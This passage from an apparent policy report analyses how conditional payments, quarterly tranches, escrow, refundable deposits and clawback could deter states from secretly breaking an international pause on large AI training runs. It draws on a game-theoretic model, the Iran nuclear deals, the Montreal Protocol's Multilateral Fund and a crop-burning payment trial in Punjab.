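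A higher false-alarm rate, f, raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating. The required rate is a weighted average of the original 32% and f, and a bigger payment gives more weight to f. No payment can lower the requirement below f. If honest states lost the money more than 32% of the time, a conditional payment would make cheating harder to deter than no payment at all, because complying would give a state too little assurance of keeping the money.

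That is plausible. In the earlier example, where each quarter has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fund that permanently stopped paying after the first alarm would cost honest states about 27% of their money over three years. If we use that 27% as f, a payment of 1 would lower the required detection rate only to 30%. If an independent review cleared most of the false alarms and each remaining one cost a single payment, f would be about 0.5% and the required rate would go back to 22%. The review might therefore add more deterrence than a much larger payment would.

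A larger payment can also make mistaken punishments rarer. Kerr and colleagues studied climate agreements in which countries see only a noisy measure of everyone's total emissions and sometimes punish each other by mistake. A recipient that gets more money is less tempted to cheat, so the other members can tolerate a higher measured total before they punish anyone. A fund for AI restraint could similarly pay more and require stronger evidence before it withholds money.

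If the rival also restarted its AI programme after a false alarm, the honest state would lose much more than the payment. Both states' payoffs would fall from 2.5 to 1.0.

### Whose money it is

By month 24 of Gan's pause, inspectors need 0.067 findings a month to deter the follower, but the two countries will fund only enough inspection for 0.056. Suppose third parties offer the follower a fully conditional payment. Governments without large AI programmes would have reason to contribute because a catastrophe would affect them too, although each would prefer the others to pay.

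| Payment to the follower from third parties | Detection rate needed | Findings a month needed at month 24 | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0.067 | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.052 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.043 | 30.6 |

A payment of 0.5 lowers the monitoring needed to below the level both countries will fund, and cooperation lasts almost seven months longer. The seven-month estimate comes from applying the lower requirement to Gan's figures for how long the follower takes to catch up.

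Third parties could also make an agreement viable at month 24 by paying for the inspections, with no conditions on either country. They would have to cover a shortfall of 0.30 per country, or 0.60 in total. A conditional payment to the follower would achieve the same result for about 0.36, because it reduces the amount of inspection needed.

Gan finds that if the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, about as long as with a payment of 0.5. The research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries, whereas the payment benefits only the follower.

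The results are much worse if the leader pays. A payment of 0.5 reduces its value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.0, so the most monitoring it will pay for falls from 0.056 to 0.037 findings a month. That is below the 0.052 the follower still needs, so the deal fails. Even a payment of 0.1 raises the shortest window in which the agreement can work from 6.89 to 7.00 months, so cooperation ends slightly earlier than it would with no payment.

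The leader also becomes harder to deter. Cooperation is now worth only 2.0 to it, and if a successful breakout would let it stop paying, inspectors would have to catch it 55% of the time instead of 32%. The same problem arises in the climate model of Kerr and colleagues. A country can pay others only out of the surplus that keeps it cooperating, so each transfer weakens its own incentive to cooperate.

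Part of the trouble is Gan's rule that the two countries split the cost of monitoring equally. With the payment in place, the inspections needed at month 24 would cost 2.82 in total, while the countries together gain 3.0 from cooperating, so both could still come out ahead if the follower used some of its payment to cover part of the leader's bill. The leader would have to hand over its money in advance so that it could not save any by cheating. Kerr and colleagues compared four arrangements, and the one that could sustain cooperation most widely had the payers deposit the money with a third party first.

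Negotiators can combine money from inside and outside the agreement, as *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements* proposes for environmental treaties. For an AI pause, outside money looks far more valuable, at least while the two rivals gain so little from cooperating after they have paid for inspections.

Paying the follower only helps if the follower is the harder country to deter. Gan's main example assumes that the leader would always need 12 months to turn a breakout into a decisive advantage. If that time shrinks as computing power grows, like the follower's, it becomes shorter than the follower's and cooperation ends at month 12.4. Paying the follower would not prevent this, so the fund would have to pay the leader too.

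### What the numbers leave out

Nobody has measured the payoffs. Gan says there is no evidence for what values to assign to survival and control, and all the results above, including the 32%, depend on those values. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. A payment that cheats lose more often than honest states will always help deterrence, but nobody knows whether $12 billion would be a large payment or a trivial one.

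Gan also has to assume what counts as a decisive breakout. In the main example, the follower only has to overtake the paused leader, even briefly. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months without responding still reaches the most advanced AI first. If all that matters is who gets there first, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the fund has much less reason to pay it.

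Gan counts monitoring costs only in resources. The War on the Rocks article warns that inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see weaknesses that an adversary could exploit later. If a government considered that exposure as costly as the inspections themselves, its monitoring cost would double, and in Gan's example the agreement would never begin.

Each country in the model is also a single decision-maker, which no government is. The payment would probably go to the treasury, while the losses from a training limit would fall on AI companies and perhaps the armed forces. A defence ministry running a secret programme might care little that the treasury stood to lose $1 billion a quarter. Governments also change. Barrett says one Canadian government ratified Kyoto without adopting the policies needed to meet its target, and the next gave up on the target.

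When pride is at stake, offering a payment could reduce support for a deal. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. Some read a version that added $40 billion for Iran, and others a version that added a threat of new sanctions. About 14% of respondents said that Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. Those in this group who saw the money or the threat approved of the deal less than those who saw neither, and they expected more public anger.

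The evidence for this backlash is limited. The drop in approval was barely statistically significant, and the researchers combined the money and the sanctions into one condition after finding no significant difference between them. Most of the respondents, recruited online, were men with degrees. A parallel survey about nuclear weapons found no backlash. Still, the people who held nuclear energy sacred tended to be closer to the regime, so they may have had more influence than the size of their group suggests. For a government that feels the same way about AI, b could be negative, and the fund might do better to offer something that does not look like a price.

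Gan solves one round of decisions at a time, with no later rounds in which the parties can reward or punish each other. Countries that expect to keep renewing an agreement have more to lose by cheating, which should make cooperation easier. But each renewal also lets the recipient ask for more money.

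## Paying in tranches after each verification

In Gan's model, a payment is a single sum that a cheating state either keeps or loses. When a fund pays quarterly over three years, the amount at risk falls with each payment, because a state that breaks the limit can lose only the money it has not yet received. The payment schedule therefore determines how strong the deterrent is and when it runs out.

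A tranche schedule has to specify the amount of each payment, the interval between payments, the condition the state must meet, who certifies compliance, and what happens if compliance is late or partial. In the example, the fund pays $1 billion each quarter after an independent body has verified compliance.

The interval between payments matters less than it seems. Monthly payments of $333 million would leave almost the same total unpaid at any moment, and inspectors would have to make three times as many findings. They would mainly help a state that was short of cash.

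A state that kept the limit but delivered its records three weeks late has done little harm, so the fund can pay when the records arrive. For partial compliance, the fund could deduct part of the money. The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, does this with the national bodies that coordinate its grants. Its *CCM Funding Agreement Standard Terms and Conditions* (2025) allows it to cut up to 30% of a year's money for each performance indicator that a body misses. In the example, a 30% cut would be $1.2 billion. That is a large penalty for missing records, but a government might willingly give up that much to carry out a forbidden training run.

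### Less to lose each quarter

The fund has $12 billion left to pay at the start of the first quarter, $4 billion at the start of the ninth and $1 billion at the start of the twelfth. If a proven violation ends the deal and inspectors catch 30% of violations, cheating in the first quarter would cost the state an average of $3.6 billion in lost payments, and cheating in the twelfth would cost it $300 million. If a secret training run is worth $1 billion to the state, the payments no longer deter cheating from the tenth quarter on, because the average loss is less than the run is worth.

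The temptation to cheat probably grows as the pause goes on. In Gan's pause, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls by more than half by month 24, when the fund would have paid out two-thirds of the money. Slow detection makes the problem worse, because if inspectors need two quarters to discover a violation, a state that starts cheating at the beginning of the eleventh quarter will collect every payment.

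The obvious remedy is to pay more of the money later. A rising schedule could start at $154 million and add $154 million each quarter, so that the twelfth payment is $1.85 billion. A schedule with a final bonus could pay $750 million a quarter and another $3 billion after the last verification. Both add up to $12 billion, like the equal schedule:

| Schedule | Unpaid at start of quarter 1 | Quarter 5 | Quarter 9 | Quarter 12 | Last quarter in which the money deters |
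|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $12bn | $8bn | $4bn | $1bn | 9 |
| Rising | $12bn | $10.5bn | $6.5bn | $1.8bn | 11 |
| Final bonus | $12bn | $9bn | $6bn | $3.75bn | 12 |

The rising schedule's early payments don't cover the recipient's costs. If the limit costs the state $700 million a quarter, as in the earlier example, the state is $1.26 billion out of pocket after the first year and does not recover its costs until the ninth quarter. A government facing an election in the second year might refuse these terms, even though the total is the same. The bonus schedule avoids this problem because its quarterly payments of $750 million cover the cost of the limit.

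The bonus schedule has another advantage that the table doesn't show. If a violation ends the deal, the state loses its later payments but also stops bearing the cost of the limit, so each later payment under the equal schedule is worth only $300 million to it. Getting caught in the first quarter then costs the state $4.3 billion (the current $1 billion payment plus $300 million for each of the other eleven quarters), and the equal schedule deters a $1 billion gain only through the fourth quarter. Under the bonus schedule, the loss also starts at $4.3 billion but never falls below $3.75 billion.

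The drawback of a bonus is how much depends on the last finding. A false alarm in the final quarter would cost an honest state $3.75 billion instead of $1 billion. The fund would save the same $3.75 billion by rejecting the claim, so both sides would have reason to fight over ambiguous evidence. Independent review therefore matters more here than at any earlier point, and the parties should probably allow several months for it. That delay would also give inspectors time to discover violations from the last two quarters.

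Even a large bonus stops deterring violations once the fund has paid it. The parties could renew the deal long before it ends, for example by adding four payments every year, so that the unpaid balance never fell below $8 billion. This would keep the deterrent strong, but the state could ask for better terms at each renewal. The fund could also spend some of the money on lasting changes, such as buying the state's chips, rather than spending it all on restraint that the state can end the day after the final payment.

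### Iran's instalments in 2014

The interim nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) combined both kinds of obligation. The parties agreed to it in November 2013 and began carrying it out on 20 January 2014. Part of Iran's reward was access to $4.2 billion of its own money, which sanctions had blocked in foreign accounts. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that January that Iran would receive $550 million on 1 February and the rest in further instalments by July.

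Iran had to act first. From 20 January it was to stop enriching uranium above 5%, stop installing centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), start diluting half of its stock of 20% enriched uranium, and keep converting the rest to an oxide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would verify these steps, and the relief would continue only as long as Iran met its obligations. The first payment was due twelve days after Iran began and would leave 87% of the $4.2 billion still to come.

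Iran seems to have kept to the main terms. Katzman and Kerr (2016) write in *Iran Nuclear Agreement*, a report for the US Congress, that Iran stopped producing 20% enriched uranium under the deal and had not built or expanded any nuclear facilities since January 2014. The instalments were not its only incentive to comply, because Iran was also getting relief from some sanctions and hoped that a final agreement would lift many more.

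The parties had planned to reach that final agreement within six months, but they didn't conclude it until July 2015, and the IAEA kept monitoring the interim terms until January 2016. The interim deal therefore lasted about two years, but its original payment schedule ended after six months, in July 2014, so any money for the remaining eighteen months required a new bargain. An AI fund could avoid bargaining under such pressure by agreeing at the start what it would pay during an extension, perhaps the same $1 billion a quarter for up to a year.

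Iran received the biggest reward at the end. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA certified that Iran had completed the first tasks of the final agreement, and the United States, the UN and the European Union stopped applying specific sanctions the same day. By then Iran had shipped low-enriched uranium to Russia, which Katzman and Kerr report lengthened the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to a year. Together, the two agreements look more like the bonus schedule than the equal one, because Iran received modest instalments for restraint and then a large reward for steps that were harder to undo.

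An AI fund would be paying with its own money, so it would have a budgetary reason to dispute a state's compliance. The six powers had no such reason, because they were releasing Iran's own funds and saved nothing by keeping them blocked. An AI fund would also be buying something less durable. Iran could not quickly replace uranium that it had diluted or shipped abroad, but a state that goes a quarter without large training runs still has as many chips as before.

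### How the Multilateral Fund pays

The longest experience with tranches comes from the Multilateral Fund, which since 1991 has helped developing countries meet their obligations under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By mid-2010 its Executive Committee, with seven members each from developed and developing countries, had approved $2.5 billion for more than 6,000 projects. Those projects were meant to eliminate about 457,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, and had eliminated 98% of that by the end of 2009.

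In its report to the treaty's members that year, the Multilateral Fund (2010) set out a model agreement for countries phasing out HCFCs, chemicals that manufacturers use in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. The model covers every part of a tranche schedule:

| Part | Rule in the model agreement |
|---|---|
| Amount | A sum for each year, which the committee promises "in principle" |
| Interval | Set by a list of committee meetings at which the country may request the next tranche |
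| Condition | Consumption within the target in every past year for which data are due, and an approved plan for the next tranche |
| Certifier | An independent organisation, chosen by the international agency that leads the project |
| Late or partial compliance | No right to the money until the country meets its obligations; possible deductions for each tonne above the target |

The country has to meet the conditions at least 60 days before the committee meets. It must also report on what it did with earlier tranches and show that it has disbursed more than 20% of the last one. Payment therefore depends on the work as well as the result, so a country that did nothing could not collect the next tranche just because a recession had reduced its consumption.

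The choice of certifier is a weak point. The lead agency, such as the World Bank or the UN Development Programme, receives fees for managing the plan and also selects the organisation that verifies the results, after consulting the country. Both the agency and the country have reason to want favourable results. An AI fund would do better to let a separate body choose the inspectors, especially when $1 billion depends on each finding.

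A country that misses a target loses its right to payment on the agreed schedule. The committee can restore the money on a new schedule once the country has caught up on its obligations. It may also deduct a fixed dollar amount for each tonne of consumption above the target in each year the country exceeded it. Once the committee has decided the case, the violation no longer blocks later tranches.

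This works for ozone because the harm grows roughly in proportion to the tonnage over target. But a single training run above the cap could produce a model that changes the balance of power. A deduction for each excess FLOP would amount to selling permission for that run, and the governments most willing to pay would be those expecting the greatest advantage from it.

Other clauses would transfer better. By signing, the country gives up any claim to further money for the reductions the agreement covers, which makes it harder to get paid twice for the same restraint. The committee also refuses to pay for converting factories installed after 21 September 2007, so nobody can build a plant to collect money for converting it. An AI fund could likewise set a date after which new data centres would not count towards a state's compensation. The country gets some protection too, because later changes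 to the committee's funding rules cannot reduce the sum it was promised.

The committee addressed the end-of-schedule problem in 2010, when it decided that new HCFC agreements should schedule the last tranche so that the country would first have to report its consumption for 2013, the year the treaty froze HCFC use. The country must keep reporting until the agreement closes, at least a year after the last target.

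#### Late requests and rare penalties

Payments were often late. At three successive meetings in 2009 and 2010, countries and agencies submitted 44 of 70 due tranches on time (63%), then 25 of 55 (45%) and 18 of 32 (56%). The committee responded by sending letters. When some countries had still not requested the last money for phasing out CFCs, an older group of chemicals, the committee gave them until the next meeting and said that any later requests would go into their HCFC plans. These countries faced delays but could still get the money.

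Over the same three meetings, the committee applied the penalty clause once, in April 2010, for non-compliance. This could mean either that the threat of a penalty usually worked or that the committee was reluctant to punish anyone. The late requests do not show which, because a country can meet its consumption target and still be slow with its paperwork.

The committee's practice had changed little by 2025, when it was still answering late requests with letters (Multilateral Fund, 2025). The agencies told the committee that the delays would not affect compliance, and it saw no sign that any of the countries were breaking the treaty's limits. In December 2024 it agreed on most of a new model agreement for HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2010 the committee planned to verify a 20% sample of small consumers each year, but under the newer procedure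 for HFCs it looks for countries that have not yet received money for such a check. Each verification may cost up to $30,000.

Developing countries as a group are ahead of the required cuts in HCFCs, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). But the agency, a campaign group, is concerned that these countries have produced more HCFCs than they consumed in every year since 2014. The surplus adds up to almost 20,000 weighted tonnes, about one and a half times their latest annual consumption. An agreement that pays a country for cutting consumption might not detect such a surplus. An AI fund could miss a similar problem if it paid for idle chips in declared data centres without checking where newly made chips were going.

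Ozone inspectors can also use atmospheric measurements. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) notes that monitoring stations detected unexpected and persistent emissions of CFC-11, which led the committee to act. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) announced pilot projects to improve this monitoring. Stations can detect a banned gas even when nobody knows which factory made it. A secret training run releases nothing as distinctive, so an AI fund that relied on declarations would have no comparable way to check them.

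The Multilateral Fund's success is limited evidence that conditional payments can restrain a government that wants to cheat. Its payments mostly cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and a manufacturer that has switched has little reason to change back. The sums can also be small. A country that uses 40 to 80 tonnes of HFCs a year to service equipment gets $158,000 to meet its first reduction target. A state that gives up large training runs gets no substitute for the models it would have built, and it may want them more each year.

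### When the recipient doubts the payer

Holding back more money strengthens the deterrent only if the state believes the fund will eventually pay, and governments have good reason to wonder whether it will. In January 2014, as officials prepared Iran's first instalment, members of both parties in the US Congress were pushing for new sanctions. The interim deal barred the United States from imposing any, and President Obama had to promise a veto, as Dawn reported. A later president or a larger majority in Congress might have acted differently.

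The Multilateral Fund's donors have been fairly reliable. By June 2010 they had paid 95% of what they pledged for 1991 to 2009, excluding disputed contributions. A 5% shortfall on $12 billion would be $600 million. Money can also fail to arrive even when donors have paid. In July 2010 the committee postponed projects in North Korea, citing poor communication with the country's ozone office and continual problems getting funds there.

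In *Money (Not) to Burn*, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025) tested what a payer can do about such doubts. They worked with farmers in the Indian state of Punjab, where many burn rice stubble after the harvest to clear their fields cheaply. The smoke is a major source of air pollution. India banned the practice in 2015, but the ban has not worked.

J-PAL's *The impact of payments for ecosystem services on crop burning in India* describes a trial with about 1,700 farmers in 171 villages. The researchers offered some farmers a standard contract, which paid them at the end of the season if a check showed that they had not burned their fields. Others received part of the money unconditionally at the start and the rest only if they passed the check. *New intervention*, a summary of the trial, reports that one version of the standard contract paid $12 an acre and that the advance was 25%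 or 50% of the total. With a 50% advance on $12, a farmer would lose only $6 an acre by burning.

Jack and colleagues found that farmers with an advance were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to comply than those with the standard contract. If payment works by being conditional on compliance, the advance should have weakened the incentive, because farmers kept that money even if they burned. Compared with farmers offered no payment, the advance raised the share who did not burn by 11.5 points. The standard contract raised it by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, according to NBER's *Paying Indian Farmers Not to Burn Agricultural Residue*.

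The estimated effect depends partly on how researchers read satellite images. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024) re-analysed the trial's data and concluded that the common way of using satellite predictions understates the effect. Three versions of that method gave estimates from 3 to 7.5 points. The main result still holds, but for any fund that pays on remote evidence, the choice of software could change who appears to have complied.

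According to VoxDev's *Reducing air pollution*, the advance could remove two obstacles. Farmers might lack the cash to rent equipment for clearing their fields, and they might doubt that the final payment would come. The two obstacles matter in different ways for a state.

#### How much to pay in advance

The first problem is that the state may not trust the fund to pay. If the state in the example thinks there is only a 50% chance that the fund will pay after a quarter of compliance, the promise of $1 billion is worth $500 million to it. That is less than the $700 million the limit costs, so the state will not join. If the fund pays half in advance, the offer is worth $750 million (the $500 million in hand and half of the other $500 million), and the state joins.

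But the advance also reduces what the state would lose by cheating. It now has only $250 million of expected money at stake, half as much as before. An advance strengthens the incentive to comply only if it also makes the state more confident about the rest. If a is the share paid in advance, and the state's confidence rises from p to p′, the condition is:

(1 − a)p′ > p

With a 25% advance, confidence has to rise from 50% to more than 67%. With a 50% advance, it would have to rise above 100%, which is impossible. Large advances can therefore strengthen compliance only among recipients that start out very distrustful, as some of the farmers may have been. A large advance would mainly help persuade other recipients to join.

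A state should also grow more confident in the fund as payments arrive. After four on-time payments, it has much better evidence that the fund is reliable than it had at signing, so there is little reason to keep paying in advance after the first year. The Multilateral Fund does something similar. Its committee usually approves the first tranche along with the country's plan, before there are any results to verify. It approves each later tranche only after proof that the country met its earlier targets, but that tranche also finances the next stage of the work.

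A shortage of cash is a weaker reason to pay governments in advance than to pay farmers in advance. A farmer may need the money to rent a machine, but most governments with a serious AI industry can borrow. Some middle-sized states might still struggle to pay for sensors, secure inspection rooms and new network equipment before the first payment arrived. The fund could buy these things directly, which would be safer than handing over cash because a state could spend a $250 million advance on about 8,000 H100s instead.

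The trial provides the least evidence about the recipients an AI fund would worry about most, those who could gain power over others by breaking the agreement. A Punjabi farmer gets about $500 an acre in revenue from rice, and burning the stubble saves some money and trouble but gives the farmer no power over the neighbours. Partial compliance also helps more with stubble burning than it would with AI training. Every unburned field makes the air a little cleaner, so an 11.5-point increase is worth having even if many farmers still burn. But if a fund paid ten states to limit AI training and nine complied, the tenth could still build the model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

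A sensible schedule for a state that is wary but probably honest might combine an advance with a bonus. For the same total of $12 billion, the fund could spend $500 million on monitoring equipment at signing, pay $700 million after each quarter's verification, and pay the remaining $3.1 billion at the end. Each quarterly payment would just cover the cost of the limit, so a state that was caught would lose $3.8 billion after costs, whether it cheated in the first quarter or the last. With a 30% chance of getting caught, that is enough to deter a state from cheating for a $1 billion gain at any point in the three years.

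The weakness of this plan is that the state would have to comply for three years before receiving any of the $3.1 billion bonus, and the governments behind the fund could change leaders and budgets in that time. Unlike a farmer in Punjab, who could only accept or refuse the contract as offered, a government can insist that the fund hand the bonus to a third party on the day they sign.

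## Escrow and clawback

If a third party holds the $3.1 billion bonus in escrow from the day of signing, the state is protected because later donor governments cannot spend the money on something else. Escrow also protects the fund, because the third party releases the money only after a finding of compliance. Clawback, where the fund pays first and demands the money back after a violation, protects mainly the state.

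Escrow and clawback give very different values of r, the share of a payment that a violator loses when inspectors catch it. A violator loses all the money in escrow, provided the holder follows its instructions. It loses money it has already received only to the extent that the fund can recover it. If the fund could recover a fifth of that money, r would be 0.2, and a payment of 1 in Gan's units would lower the detection rate needed for deterrence from 32% to 29%. The same payment held in escrow would lower it to 22%.

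### What escrow adds to tranches

If the state already trusts the fund, escrow deters cheating no better than ordinary tranches do, because the unpaid balance is the same under both.

Suppose escrow raises the confidence of the earlier state, which saw only a 50% chance of the fund paying, to 95%. The promise of $1 billion is then worth $950 million to the state, so it joins. It also stands to lose $950 million by cheating, compared with $250 million if the fund had paid half in advance. Escrow therefore works better when a state distrusts the fund, and an advance makes sense mainly for a state that needs the cash.

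However, donors have to find all $12 billion at signing. The financial cost is modest, about $195 million over the three years if the money earns one percentage point less in escrow than the donors pay to borrow it. Persuading parliaments to approve the whole sum at once, for another country's benefit, would probably be harder. The donors could instead put only the $3.1 billion bonus in escrow, at a cost of about $93 million. Or they could keep the next four payments there and top up the account each quarter, which would give the state a year's warning if the money stopped coming.

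### Instructions for the holder

A bank is in no position to judge whether a data centre broke a cap on training, so the agreement should leave it nothing to judge. It should act only on documents from the inspection body and the arbitration panel:

| What the holder receives | What it does with the money |
|---|---|
| Compliance shown | Pays the state that quarter's $1 billion |
| Compliance not shown | Keeps the $1 billion for 90 days, then returns it to the fund unless new evidence changes the finding |
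| Violation shown, but the state appeals | Keeps everything that remains |
| Violation upheld | Returns everything that remains to the fund |
| No finding by the deadline | Keeps the $1 billion until the panel decides, within a fixed period |

The last row is important because, without a deadline, a donor could block every payment by cutting the inspectors' budget, even if no one had accused the state of anything.

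Escrow makes disputes fairer because the fund cannot use the money while a dispute is under way. But the fund still gets the money back if it wins, so it has a reason to press weak accusations. Negotiators could remove that reason by sending forfeited money to an unrelated cause, such as vaccines. They should not send it to the inspectors, who would then profit from finding violations. Donors may dislike losing the money even when a state cheats them.

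The escrow holder could be a commercial bank, a central bank or an international organisation. The World Bank is an obvious candidate, because its founding articles protect its property from seizure and it already looks after money for many international funds. But the United States is its largest shareholder, which would worry a state in dispute with a fund that Washington supports. Every other holder also operates under some government's laws, and a more powerful government may be able to pressure that government.

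### The $6 billion in Qatar

In September 2023, $6 billion of Iran's money moved from South Korea to Qatar as part of a deal in which Iran released five Americans. The arrangement resembled escrow because a third country held a large sum under agreed rules. It was not escrow in the full sense, because Iran already owned the money, which South Korea had paid for oil, and the conditions concerned how Iran could spend it.

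The restrictions began long before the deal. Thomas (2023) told the US Congress that foreign banks held back Iranian funds because they feared secondary sanctions, the penalties that the United States imposes on foreigners who deal with a country under sanctions. The law firm Katten, in *Humanitarian channel in Qatar to administer $6 billion in funds*, notes that US law had not frozen the money. Moving it to Qatar still required a US sanctions waiver, which the government sent to Congress on 11 September, according to McHenry, Huizenga and Luetkemeyer (2023) in *Letter to Yellen re Iran*.

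Under the new rules, the money could buy only food, agricultural goods, medicine and medical devices, and none of it could go to Iran's government or Iranian companies. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, announced the arrangement on 18 September and said the arrangement lifted no sanctions on Iran. The Treasury would review each purchase.

Less than three weeks later, Hamas, an armed group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. On 12 October the United States and Qatar agreed to deny Iran's requests for the $6 billion (Crowley and Rappeport, 2023). Iran had not spent any of it. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said the United States kept the right to freeze the funds (Al-Monitor, 2023). Iran's mission to the United Nations replied that the United States could not back out of the agreement (Iran International, 2023).

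By then Iran had released the prisoners and could not take them back. The United States was withholding the money over an event outside the exchange, regardless of Iran's role in it. A state that limits its AI training would face a similar risk. It could not recover the training time it had given up, and a donor angry about a border war or a trade dispute might delay the next payment.

The $6 billion was still in Qatar in the summer of 2026, nearly three years after the transfer, and the parties were negotiating over what it was for. PBS's *Trump says Iran has requested a meeting with U.S* reported that the United States and Iran, which had been at war, agreed in June on an interim deal under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's president then announced that the money would return to Iran, but US officials said that nobody had released any of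 it, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran's president says $6 billion of Iranian assets in Qatar* (2026). The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026) reported in July that Qatar's government considered itself a mediator with no authority to decide alone. President Trump wanted Iran to spend the money on American goods, and US officials had discussed using some of it to compensate Gulf states for war damage.

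An AI agreement could guard against some of this. It should list every permitted reason for withholding a payment and rule out all others. The donors should issue any sanctions waivers at the start, for the whole period, because each renewal would give a government another chance to refuse. The fund could also divide the $12 billion equally among three holders in different countries and currencies, so that one government's interference would stop only a third of it.

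None of these measures would make escrow safe from the United States, which can threaten almost any international bank with exclusion from the dollar system. They would make interference easier to see and more clearly a breach. That might be enough if the United States were one of several donors and had no dispute with the recipient. A country that expected to come under US sanctions would have good reason to ask for more of its money early, even though this would weaken deterrence.

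### Deposits paid by the recipient

The state can also put its own money at risk by paying the holder a deposit when the agreement starts, which it gets back if it complies. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, worked out when such deposits would make countries contribute to something that benefits them all, such as clean air, with no world government to fine those that don't.

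The mechanism has two stages. Each country first decides whether to pay a deposit. If any country refuses, the holder of the deposits returns them all and each country is free to act as it likes. If all pay, each country then decides whether to contribute its agreed share, and the holder returns the deposits only to those that do.

Suppose four countries can each spend $10 billion on a shared benefit, and each dollar spent is worth 40 cents to every one of them. If all four contribute, each gets $16 billion of benefit for its $10 billion, a gain of $6 billion. But a country that lets the other three pay gets $12 billion of benefit for nothing. Without deposits, each country does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, so none contributes and none gains.

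A deposit of $7 billion reverses this. A country that fails to contribute now gets $12 billion of benefit and loses $7 billion, which leaves it with $5 billion instead of $6 billion. In general, if a dollar of contribution costs a country a and returns b to it, and its agreed contribution is c, the deposit d must satisfy

d > (a − b)c

In the example this is (1 − 0.4) × $10 billion, or $6 billion. Paying the deposit in the first stage is also safe, because the holder returns the money if another country refuses, and each country ends up $6 billion better off if everyone pays.

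Keeping a forfeited deposit is easier than collecting a fine, since the holder only has to refuse to return it. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, stresses that a penalty must be credible as well as large enough to deter, and a threat to keep money already held is more credible than a threat to collect it later. Gerber and Wichardt add that it is reasonable to make the depositor prove that it contributed. That would work for declared data centres, where a state can produce its records, but no state can prove that it has no secret data centres.

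A country needs enough money to cover both the deposit and the contribution. In the example, a country that could commit only $12 billion in total could contribute at most $7.5 billion, with a deposit of $4.5 billion. Gerber and Wichardt suggest that countries could proceed in small steps, getting each deposit back before they pay the next. Small steps are less useful for AI, because a state might gain most of the advantage of cheating from a single training run. Their rule that everyone must pay also lets any one country stop the whole agreement.

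#### Deposits in the laboratory

Cherry and McEvoy tested refundable deposits in laboratory experiments. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2013), each participant first chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members decided how much to contribute to the group, and those who kept their commitments got their deposits back. In a follow-up, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), participants were also uncertain how much the group would gain from their contributions. Deposits raised contributions and remained highly effective under this uncertainty.

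These results show that people understand and respond to the incentive. But they provide little evidence about verification, because an experimenter can see exactly what each participant contributed, whereas inspectors of AI training would miss many violations. If inspectors catch 30% of violations and a state forfeits its deposit only when caught, the deposit has to be more than three times the gain from cheating, or over $3.3 billion to deter a secret training run worth $1 billion.

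#### Would a powerful state deposit enough?

In Gan's model, a deposit deters a country from cheating as well as a conditional payment of the same size, because the country loses either one only if it is caught. A follower that deposited 0.5 would prolong cooperation by almost seven months, the same as if third parties had offered it a payment of 0.5, but no outside money would be needed. A deposit could also avoid the backlash that Dehghani and colleagues found among some Iranians, since nobody is offering to pay the country for its restraint.

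A deposit, however, gives no compensation to a state that would rather stay out. It also ties up that state's money and exposes it to false alarms. If an honest state had a 2% chance each year of a wrongful finding, a $3.3 billion deposit would cost it about $67 million a year on average. Deposits therefore suit countries that already want the limit but don't trust one another. Other countries would also have to be paid.

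The United States and China might well be countries of the first kind, but the deposit could be too large for them to raise. For a country that values the agreement at $300 billion, a deposit of 0.5 in Gan's units would be $100 billion, which either government could raise. But if a successful breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the country would have to deposit about 14.6, or $2.9 trillion, to bring the required detection rate back to 32%. That is most of China's foreign-exchange reserves, which are the largest in the world.

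It is also hard to see who would hold the escrowed money. Neither country would leave $100 billion where the other could seize it, and few institutions could resist pressure from both. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine, and China's leaders surely noticed. A middle-sized state with large reserves and no near-term hope of a breakout is a much more plausible depositor.

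### Getting money back from a state

Clawback leaves the fund with a claim against a government. Under sovereign immunity, one country's courts generally do not try claims against another country. The recipient can waive this immunity when it signs, and an AI fund should insist that it does. Even with a waiver, a fund that won in court would still have to collect the money. Courts apply a separate immunity to a state's property and usually refuse to let creditors take embassies, warships or central bank reserves.

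Argentina's default on its bonds at the end of 2001 shows how hard it can be to collect money from a state, even with a court judgment. NML Capital, a hedge fund that held some of the bonds, won judgments in US courts and looked for Argentine property to seize. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship about two months later. Argentina settled in 2016, after a US court had barred it from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid NML.

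NML got its money because Argentina wanted to borrow abroad again. A state that had just gained a lead in AI might not care about access to bond markets, and it would be unlikely to wait fourteen years to use that lead. The International Court of Justice could order a state to repay, but the UN Security Council is responsible for enforcing the court's judgments, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

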